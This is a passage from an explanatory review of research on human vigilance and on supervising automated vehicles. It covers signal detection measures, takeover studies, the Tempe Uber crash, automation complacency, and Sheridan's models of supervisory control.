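If d′ is 2, signals make up 5% of events, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 1.47. An observer who used it would catch only about 32% of the signals. The original criterion of 0 would be best only if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For a driver, missing an obstacle is probably far worse than tapping the brake unnecessarily, but dangerous failures are also far rarer than one event in 20.

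Real data are harder to interpret than this example, partly because many observers make almost no false alarms. If an observer with a d′ of 4 raises their criterion from 0 to 0.5, their hit rate falls from 97.7% to 93.3% and their true rate of false alarms falls from 2.3% to 0.6%. But if the experiment contains only 30 harmless events, the researcher will often count no false alarms in either period. The recorded false alarm rate then stays the same while the hit rate falls, so d′ appears to drop by 0.5 although it hasn't changed.

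The other problem is that people sometimes stop watching altogether. If the observer in the table kept the original criterion but looked away for a fifth of the late period, hits would fall to 67 and false alarms to 127. The formulas would then give a d′ of 1.6 and a c of 0.35, so the observer would seem less sensitive and more cautious when they had only looked away.

### Why people miss more over time

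One explanation is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. As this theory predicts, harder tasks and lack of sleep often produce a larger decrement. Observers also rate the work as demanding and stressful. But Mackworth's telephone call helped people who should have been exhausted, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch briefly improve performance. Some theorists reply that the brain has an energy reserve and releases it only when the task seems worth the effort. A reserve would fit the evidence on rewards, but there is little direct evidence that it exists, and adding it makes the theory harder to test.

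Other researchers think the problem is too little work. A monotonous task bores people, who then carry it out mindlessly or start thinking about something else. In some experiments, people did worse on an easy task alone than when they also had a second task, and they reported more mind-wandering as time went on. This theory doesn't easily explain why making the task harder so often makes performance worse. A middle position is that both too much and too little work harm performance. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though later work has not always reproduced this result.

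Theories based on control and motivation assume that people keep their mental resources but stop directing them at the task. In one version, the mind wanders by default and the control that prevents this weakens over time. In another, people weigh the benefit of continuing against that of thinking about something else, mostly without being aware of it. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) reports two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the growth in mind-wandering and the decline in performance. The radar operators are hard to explain on this view because they were obviously highly motivated. Perhaps knowing that the task mattered did not make watching an empty screen more rewarding.

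The remaining proposal is that observers adopt a stricter criterion. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued for this in 1961, drawing on other researchers' studies, in which false alarms had changed in step with hits, and on his own experiment with Margaret Gregory. Observers may become stricter because they start a watch expecting too many signals and then adjust to the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. A stricter criterion does not by itself rule out the other explanations, since bored or tired people may also become less willing to respond.

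### Where the dispute stands

For a long time, the main evidence against a purely criterion-based account was a 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues. Across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Earlier reviewers had thought that sensitivity fell only in particular tasks, for instance when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

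In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this loss could be an artefact of too few false alarms. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, words for animals without four legs, which were meant to make false alarms more common. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed all the words together, but it did not change when they compared the targets only with the lures, though the criterion still became stricter. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature.

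Newer methods estimate lapses separately by varying the strength of the signal. An observer who is looking will report an unmistakable signal even when cautious, so missing one suggests that the observer was not looking. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this approach in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers applied it to a larger data set and found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. A 2026 paper by McCarley's team, which Lupiáñez and colleagues cite, reports changes in the criterion, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity.

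Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but they think it is unwarranted to dismiss all such losses. They don't expect a single explanation to cover all the evidence, and Lupiáñez and colleagues take a similar view. However, the recent results lean towards lapses of attention and more cautious responding. If that is right, making a display sharper would not be enough to help a driver who has stopped looking at it.

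### Forty minutes in an automated car

Like the people Mackworth studied, a Level 2 driver watches for long periods and rarely has to act. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs there too. Their participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. Other vehicles had stopped at intersections, some at a safe distance and some dangerously close. The car could not distinguish between them, so participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw a dangerous one.

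In one experiment, 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and said afterwards that monitoring was difficult and stressful.

The same laboratory then tested 60 licensed drivers and varied how demanding the monitoring task was. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes the best success rate was only about 88%. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten minutes. Drivers did better when stopped vehicles appeared every four seconds instead of every two, and when they knew which side of the road to check.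 False alarms also fell, so some of the misses may reflect caution about reporting a danger.

The 2019 task was harder than ordinary driving. Vehicles appeared out of fog, each visible for about a third of a second, and a dangerous vehicle stuck out into the lane by only 38 centimetres. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the drop in the laboratory's studies has ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on the difficulty and complexity of the task.

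The decline was much smaller in an easier task. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 people, mostly students, a 45-minute video of a drive in a Level 2 car. A vehicle passed in the opposite direction about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 vehicles crossed the centre line. Participants had to press the space bar within five seconds of seeing one cross. The table divides the drive into four periods with 17 hazards each.

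| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 98.7% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Mean response time | 1.03 s | 1.05 s | 1.12 s | 1.11 s |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

The fall of five percentage points in detection means that the share of hazards people missed rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. The slower responses matter less, because a car at 120 km/h travels about 3 metres in the extra 0.09 seconds, whereas a driver who misses a hazard does not respond at all.

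Mishler and Chen found lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. They calculated sensitivity with a formula that Klein and Feltmate's review criticises because it can show a false decline when the criterion shifts. The practice session may partly explain the stricter criterion, since nearly one in 10 vehicles was dangerous in practice, compared with one in 20 during the drive.

### Four Level 2 systems on the road

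Researchers cannot stage dozens of hazards on public roads, so they measure alertness indirectly there. In a detection response task, the driver presses a button whenever a small signal occurs, and slower responses suggest that the driver has less attention to spare or is less alert. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues used a vibration on the skin as the signal, so the driver did not have to look away from the road.

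Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, each both manually and with its Level 2 system on. They measured how quickly drivers responded to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance worsened more over time with the automation on than in manual driving. Drivers responded most slowly in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to their interface designs, but the cars also differ in other ways.

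This comparison with manual driving matters because anyone may tire on a long drive. Greenlee's team later reached the same conclusion in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024).

But responding slowly to a test signal is different from missing a real failure, and researchers disagree about what slow responses mean. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, note that a 2018 study interpreted poorer performance on a detection task during Level 2 driving as a sign of lower mental workload. Other teams found no difference in workload between Level 2 and manual driving, and one found that prolonged supervision of the system increased it. The road study is therefore good evidence that something changes faster under automation, but it does not show how many real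 failures drivers would miss.

### How much the laboratory resembles driving

Some researchers doubt that the classic findings apply to driving. Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the decrement themselves by forcing people to watch something they have no reason to care about. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, examined the question by listing 18 features of classic vigilance tasks, such as rare signals, frequent harmless events and a long duration, and looking for them in 69 tasks from 39 publications on vigilance in driving.

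Tasks in which both the signal and the response belonged to normal driving had, on average, 36% of the classic features, while tasks that added something artificial, such as pressing a button when a light came on, had 64%. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the published driving tasks overlap little with the well-known vigilance phenomenon.

Their figures are also consistent with a milder conclusion. For the true driving tasks, the publications did not report whether another 46% of the features were present, so only about 18% were definitely absent. Among the reported features, the overlap is roughly two thirds for driving tasks and three quarters for artificial ones. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from incomplete reporting, although the unreported features may often have been absent.

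Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring also find declines. Automation strengthens this reply because a driver who no longer steers or controls speed has less to do between hazards, and so is more like Mackworth's observers. However, most of the driving evidence comes from simulators. Greenlee's task was also partly artificial by Cabrall and colleagues' definition, since drivers do not normally press a button when they see a badly parked car.

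High stakes may also help people stay vigilant. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people checking mammograms for signs of cancer did not get worse at detecting them over time. A driver's own safety is at stake too, but drivers may not feel this after months without a failure.

It is also unclear whether experiments overstate or understate how well people watch for failures. In the more demanding version of the 2019 task, 64 hazards appeared in 40 minutes, while a driver using a Level 2 system may go for weeks without meeting one. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the experiments may understate how many failures drivers miss. But a drifting car stays in view for much longer than a third of a second, so they may instead overstate it. The laboratory results support the claim that detection tends to get worse over time, but they can't be used to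 estimate how often drivers miss failures on motorways. People also miss failures because they rely too much on a system that has always worked, which studies of real cars show more clearly.

### Breaks, questions and feedback

Short interruptions can help people stay vigilant. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a version of Mackworth's clock while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. A Level 2 driver cannot simply take such a break, because somebody has to watch the road, and at 120 km/h the car travels a kilometre in 30 seconds.

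A small extra task may work as a substitute. Mishler and Chen divided participants into three groups. The first only watched the road. The second also answered eight spoken general-knowledge questions during the 45 minutes, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The third answered eight questions about the drive, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

People who answered the general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups, so they missed fewer than half as many. Their responses still slowed during the drive, and their response times did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Mishler and Chen suggest that both kinds of question kept people engaged, but that the questions about the drive also made them look away from the oncoming traffic, which cancelled out the benefit. If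 so, both underload and overload impaired detection.

The type of extra task seems to matter more than whether there is one. Mishler and Chen review earlier work in which a brief voice task every 15 minutes improved truck drivers' performance in a simulator, and in which air traffic monitors' performance stopped declining when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace. Continuous tasks that load memory tend to worsen the decline, and phone use impairs hazard detection in manual driving. Even if a few simple questions help, that does not justify letting a Level 2 driver hold a long conversation or read messages.

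Feedback also reduces the decline in vigilance, at least in short laboratory tasks. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. The standard deviation measures how much the change varied between people. Feedback kept the hit rate up and limited the shift towards caution.

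This is difficult to apply in a car. To tell drivers they have missed a hazard, the car must have detected it, in which case it could have warned them. A designer could instead insert artificial signals and give feedback on those. The National Academies review offers some support, since people who trained with frequent signals later detected more, even when signals had become rare. But learning to spot artificial signals might not make drivers better at noticing a drifting car, and they might look for the signals instead of watching the road.

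There is better evidence for changing the signal itself. People detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds), appear in a predictable place, or can be seen and heard at the same time. A car can signal the faults it detects in all of these ways.

### What an alert changes

With an alert, drivers don't have to notice the failure themselves. Average takeover times understate this benefit because they exclude drivers who never notice the failure. In the last period of Mishler and Chen's study, the miss rate was 6%. A reliable alert could have prevented most of those misses, while making the other responses only slightly faster.

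An alert shifts the job of detecting failures to the car, which, like a human observer, has a sensitivity and a criterion. As an invented example, suppose a fault detector checks the system once a minute, catches 99% of failures and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the minutes without one. If a failure occurs in one minute out of 10,000, about ten of every eleven alerts will be false. A stricter criterion would reduce the false alarms but leave more failures without an alert.

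The driver must also keep watching for failures that the car cannot detect. If the car issues an alert for 95% of its failures and the driver notices 70% of the rest, 1.5% of all failures still go unnoticed. Better detection by the car reduces this figure, but it also makes the remaining failures rarer, and people miss rare signals most often. A Level 2 car with good alerts therefore still depends on the driver's vigilance, though less often.

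An alert also doesn't explain what has gone wrong. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of a supervisory task, notes that supervisors of automated systems may have trouble finding the source of a failure and choosing the right response. A Level 2 driver whose mind has wandered may brake as soon as the chime sounds, but still has to work out what the surrounding cars are doing.

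## What happens on test tracks and public roads

Drivers in real cars seem to respond to takeover requests at least as quickly as drivers in simulators. They do much worse when the car gives no warning. In one test-track experiment, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it.

Experiments in real cars are rare. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) doubt that the usual simulator experiment resembles real automated driving. To give seven seconds' warning at 120 km/h, a car has to detect an obstacle 233 metres away, and a car that can do this reliably should also be able to brake for it. This objection is weaker for planned events such as roadworks, which the car may know about from a map, but de Winter and colleagues see no reason to test such short warnings for these events when 20 seconds or more would be possible.

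### Test drivers in California

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which control passes from the car to the driver. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *“Human” Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, used the reports from 2014 to 2017 to study how quickly test drivers took over. Their data cover 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and the mean time for each manufacturer's drivers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, mostly in simulators.

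Liang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results, but the drivers differed too. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), which analysed the first year of reports, describes test drivers as formally trained and constantly alert. Their employers told them to take over as often as they felt necessary. An owner who has been reading for an hour lacks that training, alertness and instruction.

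Some test drivers also had frequent practice at taking over. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Google about one, yet their drivers' mean reaction times were almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.83 seconds respectively. Training and instructions to stay alert may therefore matter more than how often the car fails.

Reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The technology was also improving during this period, so trust is only one possible explanation.

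The reports also leave out much of what a test driver does. California's rule starts the clock when the car alerts the driver, so the published times show how fast an alert professional responds to an alarm and do not include noticing a problem unaided. Yet humans started about three quarters of the 159,840 disengagements in an analysis that de Winter and colleagues cite. When Google simulated what would have happened without 69 such interventions, 13 ended in a collision.

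### Takeover requests in real cars

Ordinary drivers provide a better comparison. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Eriksson's team in which drivers without another task took an average of 3.08 seconds to resume control in a real Tesla and 4.56 seconds in a simulator.

Researchers at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have done much of the other work in real cars. They use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person drives a car that seems to drive itself. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees played a tablet game while the car followed another vehicle round a test track. The car signalled them to take over 9 to 11 seconds before they reached simulated roadworks marked with cones.

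Drivers took 2.91 seconds on average to take over after 4.5 minutes of automation and 3.53 seconds after 14 minutes. They had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, and after the longer period four drivers let go too soon and had to try again. Without those four, the mean after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds, so the difference was probably not due to tiredness.

No driver hit a cone, and drivers began steering slightly earlier after automation than after driving manually throughout, although they then drove a little faster and cornered a little harder. These effects were much milder than in Gold and colleagues' simulator, where drivers manoeuvred two to three times as hard after automation. But the Volvo drivers had practised the route through the cones, were travelling more slowly and got the request five to seven seconds before the cones came into view. In the simulator, the request and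 the crash scene appeared together. The earlier warning, rather than the real car, may therefore explain the milder effects.

On public roads, all the participants in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, switched off the automation within ten seconds of the request, before a car following the UN regulation would have begun to stop by itself. However, a related paper, *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (2024), describes a sample of only 30 people. Even if none of 30 people takes longer than ten seconds, up to about 10% of all drivers could.

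The drivers' hands returned to the wheel sooner than their attention returned to the road. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving. The visual attention study concludes that drivers may take over before they are aware of a threat.

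### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what drivers do when a highly reliable but imperfect automated car meets something it cannot handle. The 76 drivers in this test supervised the car, as at Level 2. All had received instructions about its limits, including that it might not react to objects in the lane, and 60 had attended classroom training. The car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too often or for too long.

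The test car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. For 16 of the drivers, it drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes. After 30 minutes, a stationary object, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car, came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front then hid the object again until swerving aside about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object.

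Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos to time each driver's response. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The drivers who crashed differed from those who did not in how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, which they rated afterwards. The table gives median times before the car reached the object and leaves out four drivers with middling ratings.

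| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.3 s before | 7.6 s before |
| Hand on the wheel, if not already there | 2.4 s before | 1.2 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.9 s before | 1.1 s before |
| Crashed | 0 | 21 |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust group acted later. Nearly all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle come closer before intervening. They may then have no time left to steer once it is clear that the car will not brake.

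Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who had failed to act may have reported high trust to explain why. Trust cannot be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. The setting was also artificial, with no other traffic and a soft obstacle, so some drivers may have felt little was at stake.

A later simulator experiment, reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the distinction between looking and being ready to act. Automation had no consistent effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard, but they began to brake or steer significantly later than in manual driving. A camera that tracks gaze can detect a driver who is looking at a phone, but not one who is watching an obstacle and waiting for the car to deal with it.

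An alert seems to make a large difference. In *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), which used a similar scenario with a vehicle swerving aside, the car issued a takeover request 18 or 9 seconds before a possible collision, and nobody crashed. However, these drivers were using a Level 3 system, so they also had different instructions about who was responsible for driving.

### Automation complacency

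Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely than is safe because it has worked well in the past. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which grows with time spent watching, it depends on what the person has come to expect of the machine. The better the automation, the less closely people watch it and the less able they are to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983.

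A 2013 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies from fields such as aviation and process control. More automation improved routine performance but made people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong. People tend to do particularly badly at the first failure after a long period without any. In the Volvo experiment, about 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

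Critics object that the term "complacency" often describes an accident without explaining it. An investigator may infer complacency because the operator missed a failure, then use complacency to explain the miss. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised this kind of objection to several popular human factors concepts in 2004. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to measure operators' monitoring before the failure, as the Volvo team did.

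Even a driver with a sensible monitoring strategy will miss some failures. Suppose a hazard leaves the driver three seconds to act, and the driver glances at the road every four seconds (both figures are invented). The driver will miss one hazard in four. Whether this counts as complacency depends on how often hazards occur and what else the driver is supposed to be doing.

The word also suggests that the person is at fault. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that drivers can lose awareness unintentionally, because people's minds wander during monotonous work. The drivers who hit the rubbish bag, by contrast, were watching it but were wrong about what the car would do, so another reminder to look ahead would not have helped them.

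### The Tempe crash

Professional test drivers can stop monitoring too. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver had been watching television on a phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report.

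| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software changes its classification several times |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The test driver looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down |
| 0.02 s | The test driver turns the wheel, which switches the automation off |
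| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms, and relied on the test driver to handle real emergencies during that second. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automation was driving.

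By the usual definition, the test driver's takeover time was 0.18 seconds, faster than any average in the research. The driver had already looked up before the alert sounded, so the figure doesn't measure the seconds lost before the alert. With the California test drivers' average takeover time of 0.83 seconds, the driver would have acted more than half a second after the impact.

The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when it first detected Herzberg, roughly 109 metres away. A driver who began braking 2.1 seconds later, as drivers in Gold and colleagues' study did after a 5-second warning, would have had 68 metres left and needed less than 30 metres to stop. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. However, a car that sounded an alert whenever it detected something it could not classify would give many false alarms.

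The test driver had formal training and an explicit duty to watch the road, but the Board gave the driver's failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to counter complacency.

### Level 2 cars on public roads

Official investigators have found similar problems in crashes of privately owned Level 2 cars. The National Transportation Safety Board found that, on one journey that ended in a crash, a Tesla had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes. Several of its other reports describe long periods of hands-off driving. According to the same preface, investigators have named overreliance on the system as a contributing factor and have asked whether manufacturers should have foreseen the misuse. But the Volvo results suggest that keeping the drivers' hands on the wheel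 would not by itself have prevented such crashes.

In many of these crashes, the car issued no takeover request. De Winter and colleagues note that Tesla's Autopilot had failed to detect the hazard in the crashes they considered. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a Level 2 car that ran into a construction vehicle on a well-lit urban expressway in December 2022. Cones, signs and the construction vehicle's tail lights marked the roadworks, but the car gave no warning. The paper attributes the crash to both the driver's overreliance on the system and the missing alert.

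Drivers also prevent crashes that the car would have caused. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with people who used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which they had to supervise. One took over when the car almost drove into a building. Another braked because the car was accelerating towards a moving train, which its display showed as a line of lorries. A third avoided an object on the road only because a passenger pointed it out. These drivers had to recognise the car's mistake as well as the hazard.

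### Level 3 cars on public roads

Much less is known about how owners of Level 3 cars respond to takeover requests. The on-road research that Bazilinskyy and colleagues review relies largely on hidden drivers to imitate Level 3 systems, and the studies of everyday travel they cite mainly concern Level 2. Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions they work in, so there may soon be fewer owners to study. At least some of these manufacturers plan to return to Level 3 or go straight to Level 4.

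An experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggests that people may not use all the freedom that Level 3 automation allows. Eight professional driving assessors rode through real traffic jams in the Netherlands in a car that imitated a Level 3 system. The researchers told the assessors they did not have to watch the road, but the assessors generally kept watching it and stayed ready to intervene.

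This is weak evidence about owners. The assessors train driving examiners, used the system only briefly, and had to describe their thoughts aloud, which would have made it hard to become absorbed in anything else. They also sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and watched the road ahead on a screen. People who have used a Level 3 car every day for months may behave differently.

### Which takeovers get recorded

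Each source of real-world data captures a different selection of takeovers. Crash investigations can show how a takeover went wrong, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the journeys on which the driver intervened in time. Interviews have the opposite bias, since drivers can only describe failures that they noticed and survived.

Each company chooses what to count in its reports. Google reported manual disengagements only when safety required the driver to take over. Some other companies gave reaction times only as upper limits, such as "less than 1 second". *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counts 5,326 disengagements up to January 2017, so the 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues timed are at most about a fifth of the total.

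Vehicle logs are more complete, but without video they may not show whether the driver took control to prevent a crash or to change lanes.

Drivers' accounts of a takeover are unreliable even a few minutes later. In the simulator experiment in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 40 people had to take over on a bend and stay in their lane. The car left its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one driver described their takeover as successful. Most drivers first steered and accelerated, but 32% of that group later remembered braking.

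## One supervisor and several machines

The drivers described so far each supervised one car. A remote assistant for driverless taxis may serve dozens, so a taxi that needs help may have to wait while the assistant deals with another. This wait can be longer than the time the assistant needs to answer. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed much of the basis for analysing such waits while studying machines too far away to steer directly.

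### Sheridan's five roles

In supervisory control, the computer usually runs the process and the person steps in only occasionally. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, also use the term when a computer summarises data for the person and turns brief commands into detailed actions. They compare this computer to a knowledgeable member of staff.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five roles. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, an online summary of his later work, lists them in chronological order. The examples in the table are for a fleet of driverless taxis.

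| Role | What the supervisor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides what the machines should do and within what limits | Chooses which streets the taxis serve |
| Teaching | Gives the computer goals and instructions it can use | Marks a street as closed |
| Monitoring | Checks whether the work is going as planned | Watches for taxis that have stopped |
| Intervening | Gives new instructions, stops a machine or takes over | Tells a stopped taxi that it may proceed |
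| Learning | Uses experience to improve the next plan | Changes the rules after a bad day |

Planning and learning can take days, but an intervention often has a deadline. A supervisor of several machines also has to divide time between these roles, because a supervisor who is helping one taxi is not monitoring the others.

### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell studied people who operated a mechanical arm remotely and saw the result of each movement only after a delay. Such delays mattered for space exploration because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they measured how delay affected the time people took to finish a simple task, and found they could sometimes predict this time from measurements made without delay.

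In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) extended the work to more complex tasks. Without instruction, most operators made a movement, waited until they could see its result, and then made the next one. An operator who corrects the arm continuously tends to overshoot because the arm has already moved further than the delayed picture shows.

With this strategy, each wait adds roughly one delay to the task:

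time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without delay and requires eight waits (both figures are invented). With the Moon's 2.6-second delay, it takes about 41 seconds. The delay slows precise work most because the operator has to make smaller movements and check each one.

One remedy is to reduce the number of waits. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes displays that draw the arm's predicted position over the delayed video, so that the operator can move further before stopping to check. Supervisory control reduces the number of waits even more. If the operator tells the machine to pick up a block and the machine makes the corrections itself, the operator may have to wait only once. Sheridan notes that supervisory control also helps without a transmission delay when the machine must react faster than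 a person can, for instance to avoid dropping something.

Companies that run driverless vehicles use the same approach. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can advise a lorry but cannot drive it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave him a similar answer in its letter and put the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels between 4 and 7 metres during the round trip, which would make remote steering difficult. The delay matters much less when the car steers itself and the assistant only answers a question, and it then matters less than whether an assistant is available.

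### What happens if nobody answers

A supervisor also has to decide how much a machine may do without approval. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale with ten levels, paraphrased here:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
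| 3 | The computer works out the options and recommends one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and takes it if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
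| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

If the supervisor is too busy to respond, a level 5 machine does nothing and a level 6 machine goes ahead. Which is safer depends on how much harm would come from waiting and from acting wrongly, a tradeoff Sheridan later analysed with Raja Parasuraman.

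At level 6, the person has plenty of time to object in the 1978 scale but only a restricted time in the 2000 revision by Sheridan, Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, an online summary of the revision, also describes a limited time to veto the action.

The time allowed for a veto may be too short to judge the proposal. If a car announces that it will change lanes in three seconds unless the driver objects, the driver has time to press the veto button but not even to count the surrounding cars, which took viewers of traffic clips about seven seconds. A supervisor of several machines needs even longer, because the countdown may start before they have seen the proposal.

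One machine can also operate at several levels of automation. A driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian on its own, but may need human approval before it crosses an unusual junction.

### How often to look

A silent failure triggers no alert, so the supervisor may also need to check on each machine. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long to wait between checks. In this model, the supervisor looks at the process, resets the controls to suit it, and then leaves it alone. The setting becomes less suitable as the information goes out of date, but each new look takes effort. The best interval gives the highest net benefit after accounting for both the outdated setting and the effort of looking.

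In preposterior analysis, the supervisor considers before each look what it might reveal, how the controls should change in each case and how much better the result would be. Averaging over the possibilities gives the expected value of looking.

A simplified example, which is not Sheridan's own formula, shows the balance. Let each look cost c. Let the cost per minute of using old information start at zero after a look and rise by g every minute. If the supervisor looks every T minutes,

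average cost per minute = c/T + gT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/g)

If c is 2 and g is 1, the best interval is two minutes and the average cost is 2 per minute. Looking every minute or every four minutes raises the average to 2.5, so a moderate error in the interval does little harm. If the process changes faster and g is four times as large, the best interval falls to one minute.

In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had participants predict a randomly varying signal and decide how long to wait before paying for a new reading. Their total cost combined the price of the readings with the squared prediction errors. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between readings, even when these were the best strategy.

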